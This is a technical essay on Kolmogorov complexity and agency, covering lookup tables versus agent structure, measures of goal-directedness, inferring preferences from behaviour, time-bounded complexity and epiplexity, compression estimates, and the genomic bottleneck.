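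The construction that nearly reaches this minimum doesn't work in all environments, because it relies on the predictor being able to recover from its early mistakes, and an agent may make a mistake it can't recover from. The lower bound also applies only to agents that succeed in all of these environments, and a delivery robot, for example, doesn't have to learn sequences that take longer than the age of the universe to compute.

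Some people have used bounds of this kind to argue that an AI system cut off from the outside world could not make itself more intelligent. *Complexity and Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) responds to a version based on the halting problem. Suppose a program decides whether other programs halt. We can write a new program that runs this decider on the new program itself and then does the opposite of what the decider predicts. The decider is wrong about the new program, which is only a few lines longer than the decider. A decider that is right about every program of up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long. Proponents then argue that, since a closed deterministic system can't raise its own Kolmogorov complexity, it can't improve without information from outside.

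Yudkowsky replies that the last step doesn't follow. A system must be highly complex to solve every problem up to a given size, but adding complexity doesn't by itself add ability, since adding "a bucket of random bits" would also make the system more complex. The predictor with h built in illustrates his point. If we replace h with a random number of the same length, the program stays about as complex but will almost certainly no longer work.

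He also stresses that the bound is only an upper limit on what a program of a given size can do. He would be astonished if a machine with 500 internal states could solve the halting problem for all machines with up to 50. A system can also become far more capable while its complexity stays the same. In his example, a 400-bit program simulates a universe in which a civilisation evolves and spends an immense time doing mathematics. The civilisation as a whole never has more than about 400 bits of complexity, yet it could solve problems far beyond human ability. It still couldn't settle every question about programs of 400 bits, so it doesn't violate the theorem.

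Observation can't easily supply the missing bits either. Yudkowsky argues that looking at the stars tells an agent where it is in the universe, but teaches it little mathematics that it couldn't have learned from a large enough simulation. If a light in the sky flashed the answers to halting problems, an agent could benefit only if it trusted the light from the start, because it couldn't check the answers.

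## Does a preference for simple policies select agents with goals and models?

A short program that does well in many environments is too short to store the right response to every situation, so it must work out at least some of its responses. It could do so with a goal, a model of the world, and a procedure for finding actions that the model predicts will achieve the goal. If every short, successful program worked this way, a preference for simplicity would select agents with goals and models. Nobody has proved that they all do, and the theorems so far establish much less.

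### The agent structure problem

The agent structure problem is whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internal structure. Behaviour is agent-like when the policy moves the world to a state it would not otherwise have reached. John Wentworth described a version of the problem in 2022, and *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* sets out what a theorem would need. Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent has three parts: a world model that starts out uninformed and updates on observations, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of values used to pick the preferred outcome.

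His proposal filters a large set of policies:

1. Run every policy for T steps in every environment of some varied class.
2. Measure how far each policy's overall performance falls short of the ideal, and discard those whose shortfall is more than ε.
3. Discard policies with a description longer than L bits.
4. Ask how much agent structure the remaining policies must have, on a scale where a lookup table might score zero and an ideal agent gets the top score.

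Altair hopes for a function of L, T and ε that gives this minimum amount of structure and approaches the top of the scale as T grows and ε shrinks.

The class of environments must be varied because a narrow class may be solvable by a simple trick that nobody would call an agent. For example, following the left wall always leads to the end of a maze without loops. The length limit L must be at least the length of a real agent's description, or it would exclude agents too.

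The first three steps are definitions that can each be made precise in several ways. The fourth contains the claim that needs proof. Altair says it is "still not a conjecture" because he has not defined most of the objects in it, including the degree of agent structure. Whether the claim holds might also depend on the order in which T grows and ε shrinks. He would find a disproof just as exciting, such as a set of policies that approach perfect performance with no agent structure.

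### Why a length limit excludes lookup tables

Performance alone can't exclude lookup tables, because a large enough table can copy any policy for a finite time T. But a table that covers whole histories grows exponentially with T, so a fixed limit L excludes such tables once T is large enough.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* turns this into a test. A box contains a program of known length, and it appears to add 1,000 zeros to the end of any string it receives. If the box used a table, N tested inputs and their outputs would fill 2N entries. With no repeated strings, each entry takes log₂(2N) bits in the shortest encoding, so the table takes at least

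2N log₂(2N) bits.

Suppose the program is 10,000 bits long. After 502 correct answers, a table would need at least 10,011 bits, so the box can't be using one. For a program of a million bits, ruling out a table takes about 31,400 correct answers. A real table would be even longer, because it would also need code to translate the strings and search the entries.

Listing a policy with four equally common actions takes two bits per situation, so a 10,000-bit program can list actions for at most 5,000 situations.

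The test excludes only pure lookup tables. The box might compute some other function that agrees on every input we tried. One of Harwood's commenters pointed out that it might also combine computation with lookup, by computing the remainder when the input is divided by some number and then looking up the result in a small table. Harwood accepts this, and replies that computing the remainder already captures something important about the function.

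Mixtures matter more for policies than for Harwood's box. Another commenter noted that the number of different outputs limits the size of a table used this way, and a policy with four actions has only four. A short policy could therefore sort all situations into a few types by a crude rule and look up an action for each type.

### Short programs that don't plan

"Always take the first action" is about as short as a policy can be, and it has no goal, model or search. Altair's filter would remove it for poor performance in most classes of environments. The wall-following rule is more of a problem, because it is both short and successful in its class. It would fail in a more varied class, but that leaves open the original question of whether every short policy that succeeds there is an agent.

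The effect of the limit also depends on which description it applies to. Suppose 50,000 bytes of code train a chess-playing neural network through self-play, and the finished network takes up a billion bytes. If the training is deterministic, the network's policy has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most about 50,000 bytes, because a single program can train the network and then run it. The policy would therefore meet a limit of 100,000 bytes on K(π), but the finished network would exceed the same limit on the program that chooses the moves.

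Neither limit would determine whether the player searches through future moves or recognises good positions at a glance. A program can also train a network to copy a searching player, and the network then plays without searching. The copy's K is not much larger than the original's, since the training adds only a little code.

### What robustness implies for finite automata

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from the Dovetail Research Fellowship, excludes tables without a length limit and proves that the remaining policies share a particular feature. Its environment grows in layers, each of which adds states and goals and keeps the old ones. A policy's performance is the sum of its probabilities of success over all pairs of starting state and goal. Its robustness is the rate at which this sum increases as the environment grows.

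Suppose there are n rooms, each with a lamp that turns red or green when the agent presses the button of that colour. The agent can't leave its room, and it succeeds if the lamp is red after the first press and green after the second. It can start in any room with the lamp in either colour, so there are 2n starts. A table that covers 50 rooms succeeds from 100 starts, whether there are 50 rooms or a million, while the policy "press red, then green" succeeds from all 2n.

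A finite table needs some default action for the inputs it doesn't list. The post proves that

performance of the table ≤ constant + performance of always taking its default action.

Every input includes the start and the goal, so if a combination of the two isn't in the table, the agent will take the default action for the whole run. The table contains only finitely many combinations, and they add at most a constant to its performance. In the rooms, "always red" and "always green" both fail from every start, so no table's performance can keep growing.

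The second half of the theorem assumes that the policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the goal, the start and the history one symbol at a time, then takes the action attached to the state it ends in. Suppose its performance grows faster than that of every policy with only one action. Then it can't be a table, which is a default action with a finite list of exceptions, so at least two of its actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. For each of these actions, some of the inputs must have more symbols than the automaton has states, so the automaton must return to a state it has already visited while reading them. So there must be a loop on the way to each of the two actions.

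Two internal states are enough for the rooms. The automaton starts in a state labelled "red" and stays there while it reads the digits of the room's number. The first recorded press moves it to a state labelled "green", where it stays. The automaton's loops let it ignore the room's number, however long it is. In a table, every loop leads to the default action.

A single loop can serve both actions, although the post describes the two loops as distinct. For example, a policy that presses red after an even number of symbols and green after an odd number needs only one loop through two states.

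This proves that behaviour can reveal something about structure, though only very modest structure. The automaton in the example has no model of the lamp and makes no plans. The post acknowledges that loops are a long way from agency, and interprets them only as a sign that the policy uses a pattern its inputs share. The theorem also does not apply when a single action does fairly well. If "always red" succeeded from half of the 2n starts, even a perfect policy would do only twice as well, and the theorem requires a faster rate of growth. A similar result holds for automata with a stack for memory, but the post leaves general computers to future work.

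### Goals as short descriptions

None of these results is about goals. Michele Campolo has argued that goals and simplicity are connected because a goal is a compressed description of behaviour. For example, "It is trying to get out of the maze" describes what an agent does at every junction, and the same description applies in a larger maze.

Let D be the map of a maze, and let p be a short procedure that reads the map and assigns rewards: 1 for the exit and a small penalty for every other square. A fixed learning algorithm then turns the rewards into a policy π. The map, p and the algorithm are together enough to reproduce the policy, so

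K(π|D) ≤ K(p) + O(1).

This is the earlier upper bound on the complexity of optimal policies, given the environment. It stays the same however large the maze is. If the rewards follow no pattern, describing them takes about as many bits as listing the actions, so describing the policy by its goal saves nothing.

A policy that pursues a simple goal has a short description, but so can a policy that pursues no goal. In a discussion of the policy "always choose action A", Campolo agreed that such an agent isn't goal-directed, mainly because it does nothing to ensure it can still perform A if something goes wrong. Another commenter suggested that the agent's goal is too local, since it concerns only the agent's own output, and Campolo agreed that locality was a useful distinction.

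Description length also doesn't measure how hard an agent pursues its goal. Campolo's example is a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best tenth of its options instead of taking the best one. Its description is almost the same as a full optimiser's, but it pursues its goal much less hard.

Every policy is optimal for some goal, because we can always define a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the policy does and 0 for anything else. A useful measure of goal-directedness therefore has to penalize complex goals.

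### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, has proposed a measure with such a charge. Let U be a utility function, which scores the agent's whole history, and ζ a prior, which represents beliefs about the environment. Let ξ again be Solomonoff's mixture of all computable environments. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some U and ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

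K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ξ‖ζ) + g.

The term D(ξ‖ζ) is the relative entropy between the two priors. It penalizes beliefs that differ from Solomonoff's prior, because otherwise one could justify any behaviour with the belief that all other behaviour leads to disaster.

Suppose the goal takes 100 bits to describe, the prior is ξ itself, and every policy that does as well as π has a complexity of at least 5,000 bits. Then π scores at least 4,900. A reward for doing exactly what π does adds nothing to π's score, because describing this reward takes about as many bits as describing π.

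π does as well as itself, so it is one of the policies π′, and g can never exceed K(π). So a short policy can't score highly, however well it performs. "Always take the first action" scores about zero, which seems right, but a strict limit on length would also exclude the policies that are most goal-directed by this measure. Campolo takes the sign of a goal to be that a policy is simple for the size of its environment, whereas in Kosoy's measure the sign is that the policy is complex for the size of its goal.

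A policy may be much more complex than the goal it pursues, even with unlimited computing time, because Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable. No program can exactly follow the instruction "the best policy for U and ζ", and a better approximation may need extra information about which programs halt. Kosoy noticed this after first concluding that the measure had to count computing time. She had thought that, with unlimited time, the instruction would describe the policy completely and leave nothing for g.

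Kosoy's 2023 research plan, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, includes a later version of the measure, called ADAM. One reader objected that some strong optimisers would still score poorly. A short program can approximate the best policy by brute force for an enormous number of steps, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. Such a program may pursue its goal extremely well and still be only slightly longer than a description of the goal. Kosoy agreed that the point was important. She expects the version without time limits to be only "a toy model", and thinks a realistic one would account for how much computation a program uses.

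A high score also doesn't yet identify the agent's goal. Kosoy conjectured in the plan that the utility function is essentially unique, but a reader suggested changing it only in situations the agent never reaches, for example by making it zero after an action the agent never takes. The same policy is still optimal, and Kosoy accepted that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, another reader constructed two quite different utility functions that both make "always take the same action" optimal under a suitable prior. Kosoy has listed possible repairs to the conjecture.

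Other measures do not use program length. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines one by adapting a maximum-entropy method for inferring rewards from behaviour. The paper gives algorithms for computing this measure, whereas K is uncomputable. The measure can be applied to a known utility function or to a class of candidate utility functions.

### Three bad explanations of the same behaviour

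Kosoy's measure assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. People often aren't, so an observer inferring their goals must also infer their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that looking for the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem.

They split a person's policy π into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p,R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π. The observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation can't narrow down the compatible pairs.

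Suppose Ann buys a lottery ticket every Friday and on no other day. A sensible explanation might be that she wants money and overestimates her chance of winning. Three other explanations fit equally well:

| Pair | Planner | Reward | What it implies about Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Follows π whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| (p_g, R_π) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does |
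| (−p_g, −R_π) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | She always does the worst thing she can |

The first planner doesn't use the reward. On a Friday, the second compares a reward of 1 for buying a ticket with 0 for not buying one, and buys the ticket. The third compares −1 for buying with 0 for not buying and chooses the lower reward, so it also buys a ticket.

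These pairs are almost as simple as any explanation can be, because of two inequalities:

1. A fixed program can apply any planner to its reward function and obtain the policy. For every compatible pair, K(π) ≤ K(p,R) + c.
2. A fixed program can build each of the three pairs from the policy, for example by attaching a reward of zero. For each of them, K(p,R) ≤ K(π) + c.

So no compatible pair can be more than 2c bits simpler than these three. If Ann's full behaviour takes a million bits to describe and c is a few hundred, the difference is negligible.

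A similar argument shows that simplicity hardly distinguishes a goal from its opposite. If (p,R) is the sensible explanation, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward and then acts as p would. Then (−p,−R) predicts the same behaviour, and its complexity differs from that of (p,R) by at most a constant. Under this explanation, Ann wants to lose money but mistakenly acts as if she wanted to gain it.

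Penalising only the reward's complexity doesn't help, since the first pair has the simplest possible reward. Penalising only the planner's complexity favours the other two pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex. That excludes all three pairs, but one could still meet the requirement by using the first pair in half of all situations and the second in the rest.

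These results are proved for any programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because one can design a language that gives any chosen string, including the sensible pair, a two-bit code.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the other three, mainly because it contains a great deal of detail about people's biases. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to get all such differences right. They also point out that people disagree about what is rational, and that thousands of years of thought haven't produced a simple method for inferring preferences from behaviour.

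### Could Occam's razor be enough after all?

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that these reasons show that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the behaviour, which is complex too. Perhaps the shortest program for Ann's behaviour π runs her actual planner p on her actual goals R. The degenerate pairs all contain π, so their shortest descriptions would then contain p and R, and a search in order of simplicity would find the sensible pair first. Kokotajlo doesn't believe this hypothesis, but he thinks Armstrong and Mindermann haven't ruled it out.

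Armstrong answered that the sensible pair determines both Ann's behaviour and a list of how far she goes wrong in each situation, so the pair must be at least as complex as the behaviour and the list together. Unless there is a simple way to derive the list from the behaviour, the pair is more complex than the behaviour alone. Nobody has found a simple way, and Armstrong took that as evidence that none exists.

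That evidence is weaker than it seems, because K ignores computing time. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, there is a simple derivation. It runs all programs of length K(π) in parallel until one reproduces the behaviour, then reads the planner and the goals from that program. The instructions are short, apart from the few dozen bits needed to specify K(π), but nobody could ever carry them out for a person. We should therefore expect them to be absent from the history of philosophy whether or not the hypothesis is true.

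Kokotajlo also objected that the argument would prove too much, because in any science one can reverse parts of a theory so that the changes cancel out, and Occam's razor still seems to work. Armstrong replied that scientists are trying to predict events, and both versions of a theory make the same predictions. Predicting Ann's behaviour is the equivalent task, and Occam's razor can help with that. Dividing her behaviour into goals and mistakes is a separate step, and choosing the wrong division would mean helping her to lose money.

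Even if the hypothesis is true, the sensible pair is simpler than its rivals by only a bounded number of bits. A margin of 20 bits would make it a million times as probable as a rival under the weights that Solomonoff's method uses, but another reasonable language could shift the difference by 20 bits or more and reverse the result. More data can't settle which pair is right, because all the pairs predict exactly the same behaviour.

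Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion and argues that behaviour alone can be enough to identify an agent's utility function. Her measure rejects all three degenerate pairs. Rewarding Ann for exactly what she does gives a score of about zero, and so does a reward of zero for everything, because any short policy satisfies it equally well. The measure rejects the third pair, in which the agent always works against its goal, because the score depends only on how well an agent achieves its goal. That restriction is an assumption about planners that doesn't follow from a preference for simplicity.

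Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and think people must share some of them because we often agree about when someone is being irrational. Their theorem applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. Someone who can read an agent's program may be able to tell whether it computes its actions from a stored goal, even if another program would act exactly the same way.

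For such programs, Kokotajlo's hypothesis becomes a version of the agent structure problem, namely whether the shortest program for a given behaviour runs a planner on a goal. The shortest program for perfect chess plausibly does, since a full search and the rules of chess take very little code, and no shorter method is known. Adding a planner and a goal to the wall-following rule would only make the program longer, so the shortest program for that behaviour almost certainly doesn't use them.

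## What changes when computing time is limited, and can any of this be measured?

An agent that has to act in reasonable time may need a program far longer than its Kolmogorov complexity. The short program that plays perfect chess by exhaustive search could never finish, and programs fast enough to use store far more information. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, but AlphaZero's neural network, which DeepMind trained only on games against itself, has tens of millions of parameters.

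In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask where the information in those parameters came from, since a short program could repeat the whole training. They answer that the computation produced the information, at least for observers with limited computing power.

A time limit only rules programs out, so every lower bound on K also holds for fast agents, though it may be far too low to be useful. The upper bound on the complexity of optimal policies no longer applies, because its proof relies on a planner that tries every policy.

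### Two ways to count time

One option is to fix a limit of t steps in advance. Time-bounded complexity, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Leonid Levin's measure, Kt(x), has no fixed limit and adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines it as

Kt(x) = min { l(p) + ⌈log₂ t⌉ : U(p) prints x in at most t steps },

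where the brackets mean rounding up. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) also covers versions in which the program receives random bits.

To apply both measures to chess players, let t be the number of steps before the first move. The figures below are round numbers for illustration.

| Player | Program length in bits | Steps before the first move | Length plus log of time |
|---|---|---|---|
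| Searches every line of play | 4,000 | 10^50 | 4,167 |
| Trains a network, then plays | 400,000 | 10^21 | 400,070 |
| Has the trained network stored | 640,000,000 | 10^11 | 640,000,037 |

Under a limit of 10^12 steps, only the player with the stored network qualifies. Levin's measure favours the exhaustive search, whose running time adds only 167 bits even though it would take about 3 × 10^24 years at 10^18 steps per second. Neither measure shows that a strong, fast player must be large, since a much shorter program that nobody has found might play just as well.

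Levin's measure counts one stored bit the same as a doubling of the search time. Suppose an agent can test guesses at a 20-bit code internally, at one step per guess. If it stores b bits of the code and searches for the rest, the search takes up to 2^(20 − b) steps, so the total is b + (20 − b) = 20 bits for every b, ignoring the fixed length of the search program. If the agent is limited to 1,024 steps, it must store at least ten bits to be sure of finding the code.

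*Algorithmic Statistics* gives a reason for using the logarithm of running time in Kt. Moving a program to another machine may multiply its running time by a constant, which adds a constant to the logarithm, just as the move adds a constant to the program's length. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) notes that Kt for a string of n bits is always between log₂ n and about n + log₂ n. The lower bound holds because printing n bits takes at least n steps, and the upper bound holds because a program can always contain the whole string.

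Unlike K, Levin's measure is computable, as *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) points out. A machine can try every combination of program and time limit in order of increasing total until one prints x. Every run has a time limit, so a program that would run forever can't stall the search. But this is little help in practice, because for 1,000 coin tosses the search would typically take on the order of 2^1000 steps.

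Limiting time also complicates the idea of shared information. A program can quickly multiply two large primes, but nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their product. A fast program that is given the primes therefore needs no further description of the product, while being given the product does little to shorten its description of the primes. Without a time limit, the two reductions in description length are equal up to small terms, but with one, the amount of information an agent and its environment share can depend on which of them the program is given.

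### Structure that a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues apply a time limit to prediction. Let X be random data, such as a dataset that someone is about to collect. A program P must assign a probability to every possible dataset within T steps. The best program, P*, minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its probabilities. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X). The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures how random the data look to this observer. A thousand coin tosses have an entropy of 1,000 bits and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign probability ½ to every toss.

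A good predictor can be smaller than the epiplexity. A program d bits shorter than P* needs at least d more bits to encode the data, because otherwise the combined length of the program and the encoded data would be less than it is for P*. If d is 1,000 and the data consist of a billion items, the increase could be as small as a millionth of a bit per item.

Pseudorandom generators show how the definition differs from time-bounded K (K^t), which limits the time for printing a string but not the time for finding a program that prints it. A generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on them. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output a million. A program containing the seed and the generator's code prints the output quickly, so the output's K^t is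 at most 256 bits plus the length of that code. But an observer without the seed can't find it in a reasonable time. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such an observer, the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly the full million bits and its epiplexity is close to a constant.

They also trained networks on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours' colours, so an eight-bit number specifies the whole rule. The networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps:

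- Rule 15 gives simple, periodic behaviour. The networks learned it quickly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low.
- Rule 30 looked random to the networks, which made no progress. Entropy was high and epiplexity low.
- Rule 54 gives a mixture of order and disorder. The networks kept improving as they received more computing power, and epiplexity was high.

All three generating programs have practically the same length, so K could hardly distinguish them.

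More computing power can make the best model simpler. In another experiment with rule 54, the networks had to predict 64 steps ahead. At smaller computing budgets, the best networks predicted the final row directly, and their epiplexity rose with the budget. Above a certain budget, networks that worked through the evolution in 16 stages did better, and the epiplexity suddenly fell. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned to apply the short rule repeatedly, while the direct ones had to learn how larger patterns move and collide. Chess also has both kinds of solution, but the simple one, exhaustive search, only wins at a budget that is out of reach.

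A predictor may also need skills that the process generating the data never used. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first, but a reader has to work out who did it from the clues. In one test, each sequence came from a random table of transition probabilities with eight columns, and the number of columns hidden from the network varied. Epiplexity was higher when only some were hidden, because the network had to use the visible columns and infer the others from the sequence, than when all or none were hidden and one strategy was enough. Finzi and colleagues suspect that there is no fixed limit on how much longer the best predictor can be than the generating program.

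The claim that realistic data contain a large amount of learnable structure rests on measurements of trained networks. The proven result is much weaker. Assuming that certain cryptographic functions exist, there are data whose epiplexity grows at least like the logarithm of their length. For a million bits of data, this lower bound is only on the order of 20 bits.

The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the position followed by the moves. It is easy to work out the position from the moves but hard to do the reverse. The harder order gave higher epiplexity at large computing budgets. After further training on 50,000 examples, the networks trained on that order solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were better at judging who was ahead. But Finzi and colleagues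 stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at a particular task, because the structure it measures may be irrelevant to that task.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses "epiplexity" in a second sense, mainly for the Shannon information shared between an agent's internal state and the structure of its environment. This quantity describes what a particular agent has learned, whereas the original describes data.

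### What compressors can and cannot show

The combined length of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper bound on K, but different compressors can give very different bounds for the same string.

Lempel–Ziv codes, the family used in gzip, compress a string by finding repeated passages. One version cuts the string into phrases, each made of an earlier phrase plus one new bit, and stores each phrase as the earlier phrase's number and the new bit. It splits a thousand zeros into 0, 00, 000 and so on, giving 45 phrases that take 252 bits to store.

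Prequential coding predicts each item with a model trained on the earlier ones, and uses log₂(1/p) bits to encode an item the model gave probability p. The unpacking program can train the same model as it decodes, so the file doesn't have to contain the model. A very simple model estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of bits so far + 2). A slightly better one keeps separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. The table doesn't include fixed code.

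| String of 1,000 bits | Shortest program | Lempel–Ziv | Prequential, one count | Prequential, separate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 10 | 252 | 10 | 11 |
| 010101… | about 10 | 378 | 1,005 | 19 |
| Binary digits of π | about 10 | over 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Coin tosses | about 1,000 | over 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

None of these methods can distinguish π from coin tosses, although a better model could.

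The block decomposition method, developed by Hector Zenil and colleagues, is meant to detect patterns other than repetition. It uses a table of estimated complexities for very short strings. Researchers built the table by running huge numbers of tiny machines and counting how often each string came out, since by the coding theorem simpler strings come out more often. The method cuts a longer string into blocks, for instance of 12 bits. For each distinct block, it takes the table's value and adds log₂ of the number of times the block occurs. The sum of these results is the estimate for the whole string.

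This formula ignores the order of the blocks, so its result isn't an upper bound on the string's complexity. Suppose we toss a coin 1,000 times and write 12 zeros for every head and 12 ones for every tail. The string's complexity is about 1,000 bits, but the formula adds only the complexities of two simple blocks and about 9 bits for each block's repetitions. The method can be useful for strings too short for ordinary compressors, but its values need more caution than the size of a compressed file.

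Differences in complexity are even harder to estimate. Ruffini's Δ, the fall in complexity that a regulator achieves, is one unknown complexity minus another. Suppose the regulator turns a million binary digits of π into a million zeros. Measured with a Lempel–Ziv compressor, the fall would be nearly a million bits, but the true fall is close to zero because very short programs can generate both strings. Subtracting one upper bound from another gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the difference. Estimates of mutual information based on compressed file sizes have the same problem.

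### How many bits does a network learn?

Researchers often use a difference of this kind to estimate how much a model has learned. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 100 times in 1,000 tosses. The prequential code with one count takes 474 bits, while the final model, in which the chance of heads is about one in ten, would need 469 bits for the same tosses. The difference of about 5 bits estimates the information in the model, and is roughly the number of bits needed to state the coin's bias as precisely as 1,000 tosses can reveal it.

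For a neural network, this difference is the area under its training-loss curve and above its final loss. Finzi and colleagues apply the idea to published curves for much larger models. If a network could be as large as necessary, its estimated epiplexity after D tokens would be

S = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β),

where β and D₀ describe how fast the loss falls as data increase. For text, β is 0.285 and D₀ about 1.5 billion. A trillion tokens then give about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, which is about 3% of the total code length. The same formula gives only about 1.3 billion bits for a trillion tokens of 8-by-8-pixel images.

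These numbers depend on fitted curves and on the difference between two upper bounds. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't rigorous. Even if the model has a description of the estimated length, that description may take too long to run.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the subtraction. A "student" network generates candidate training examples from its own predictions, and a "teacher" network, trained on real data, picks one. The file stores only which candidate the teacher picked. If the two networks' predictions are similar, almost any candidate will do, and recording the choice takes few bits. Anyone with the file can regenerate the candidates from a shared random seed, repeat the student's training and obtain the same network.

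Tests of the method used networks with 100 million parameters trained on two billion tokens. Storing each parameter in 32 bits takes 3.2 billion bits, and the full prequential code was even longer because it also contained the training data. The new code took less than 4 bits per parameter, and close to 1 bit per parameter for language models with the usual balance of size and data. At the same level of performance, larger networks had shorter codes than smaller ones, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much a network has learned.

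The method gives an upper bound on the complexity of the student, not the teacher. Writing the file can be impossibly slow, so Qiu and colleagues usually calculate its length without producing it. The code also includes whatever the student learned and later forgot, so shorter descriptions probably exist. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither this method nor the prequential one naturally gives a signal that takes little compute and could directly steer a network's training.

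### The "policy complexity" of psychology

Psychologists use "policy complexity" to mean I(S;A), the mutual information between states and actions, rather than program length, so they can estimate it for a person from a few hundred key presses. *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* describes it as the average number of bits needed to encode a policy, but this average is the number of bits per decision for someone who already has the policy.

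*Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* treats this information as mentally demanding and assumes that people have a limited capacity for it. A person who lacks the capacity to match every state with its best action must compress the policy by letting the action depend less on the state. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* plots the highest average reward possible at each level of I(S;A). In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani extend the measure to whole sequences by adding up the information that an agent will need for all its future decisions on the way to a goal.

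Suppose a panel has 1,024 lights, each with its own numbered button, and the lights come on equally often. The policy "press the button with the same number as the light" has an I(S;A) of ten bits, which is the maximum for 1,024 buttons. Its program is one line that copies the number.

Now suppose a door has to open for all but 1,000 of a million badges, and those 1,000 were picked at random. Every badge is equally likely to arrive. The action is nearly always "open", so I(S;A) is only about 0.011 bits, and a psychologist using that measure would call the door's policy extremely simple. But the program has to contain the list of refused badges, so it needs about 11,400 bits.

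If a policy is deterministic and all n states are equally common, K(π) is at most about n × I(S;A), plus a small amount for the actions' frequencies. This is the length of a table that lists the action for each state and gives common actions short codes. The door's policy comes close to this limit, which is about 11,400 bits (a million states times 0.0114 bits), while the panel's policy is far below the limit.

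I(S;A) is also easier to measure because it depends only on the frequencies of states and actions. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* estimates it by averaging over the possible frequencies, weighting each by how well it fits a person's choices. No amount of this data would give K(π), because the frequencies don't show whether a short rule produced them.

### What limits the complexity of a trained network?

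A trained network's weights are no more complex than everything that went into producing them, because a program can run the training again. If training is deterministic once the random seed is fixed, then, up to a constant,

K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed).

For AlphaZero, the limit is only the training code plus the seed, because there are no outside data to include.

For a language model, the data make the limit much higher. Qiu and colleagues take 20 training tokens per parameter as the usual balance. The fitted curve for text leaves about 2.4 bits of unpredictability per token even after perfect training, so the compressed data alone take about 49 bits per parameter, more than the 16 or 32 bits used to store each parameter. The code of Qiu and colleagues gives a much better bound here, at least for the student network.

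The order in which parallel processors add up numbers can vary from run to run, so repeating the training exactly would also require a record of that order. If the network learned by acting in the world, its observations count as data. The bound also assumes unlimited time. A user who lacks the computing time to repeat the training has to store the weights in some form, as with the chess player.

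### The genome and the brain

The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each of which can take one of four values, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits. *Lost in translation* likens this to roughly the content of an old compact disc, and gives a common estimate of 10^14 bits for the connections in the brain before birth, assuming only one bit per connection. That is about 17,000 times what the genome can hold.

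The genome of the nematode worm *C. elegans* has more than enough room to specify how its neurons connect. It holds up to about 200 million bits, and a complete table of which of the worm's 302 neurons connect takes about 90,000. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that specifying the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10^15 bits.

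Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that because the genome is small, evolution has had to compress the brain's wiring into general rules instead of specifying individual connections. He also argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms. Much behaviour is present at birth or soon after. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Different species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Learning fills in the details. Young rats form a map of space the first time they explore, but what the map contains depends on the place.

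The numbers support the claim that the genome can't list the connections, but they don't show how complex the wiring is, because the length of a list is only an upper bound on the wiring's complexity. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size. Chance events during development could also make the wiring complex without adding any information about the world.

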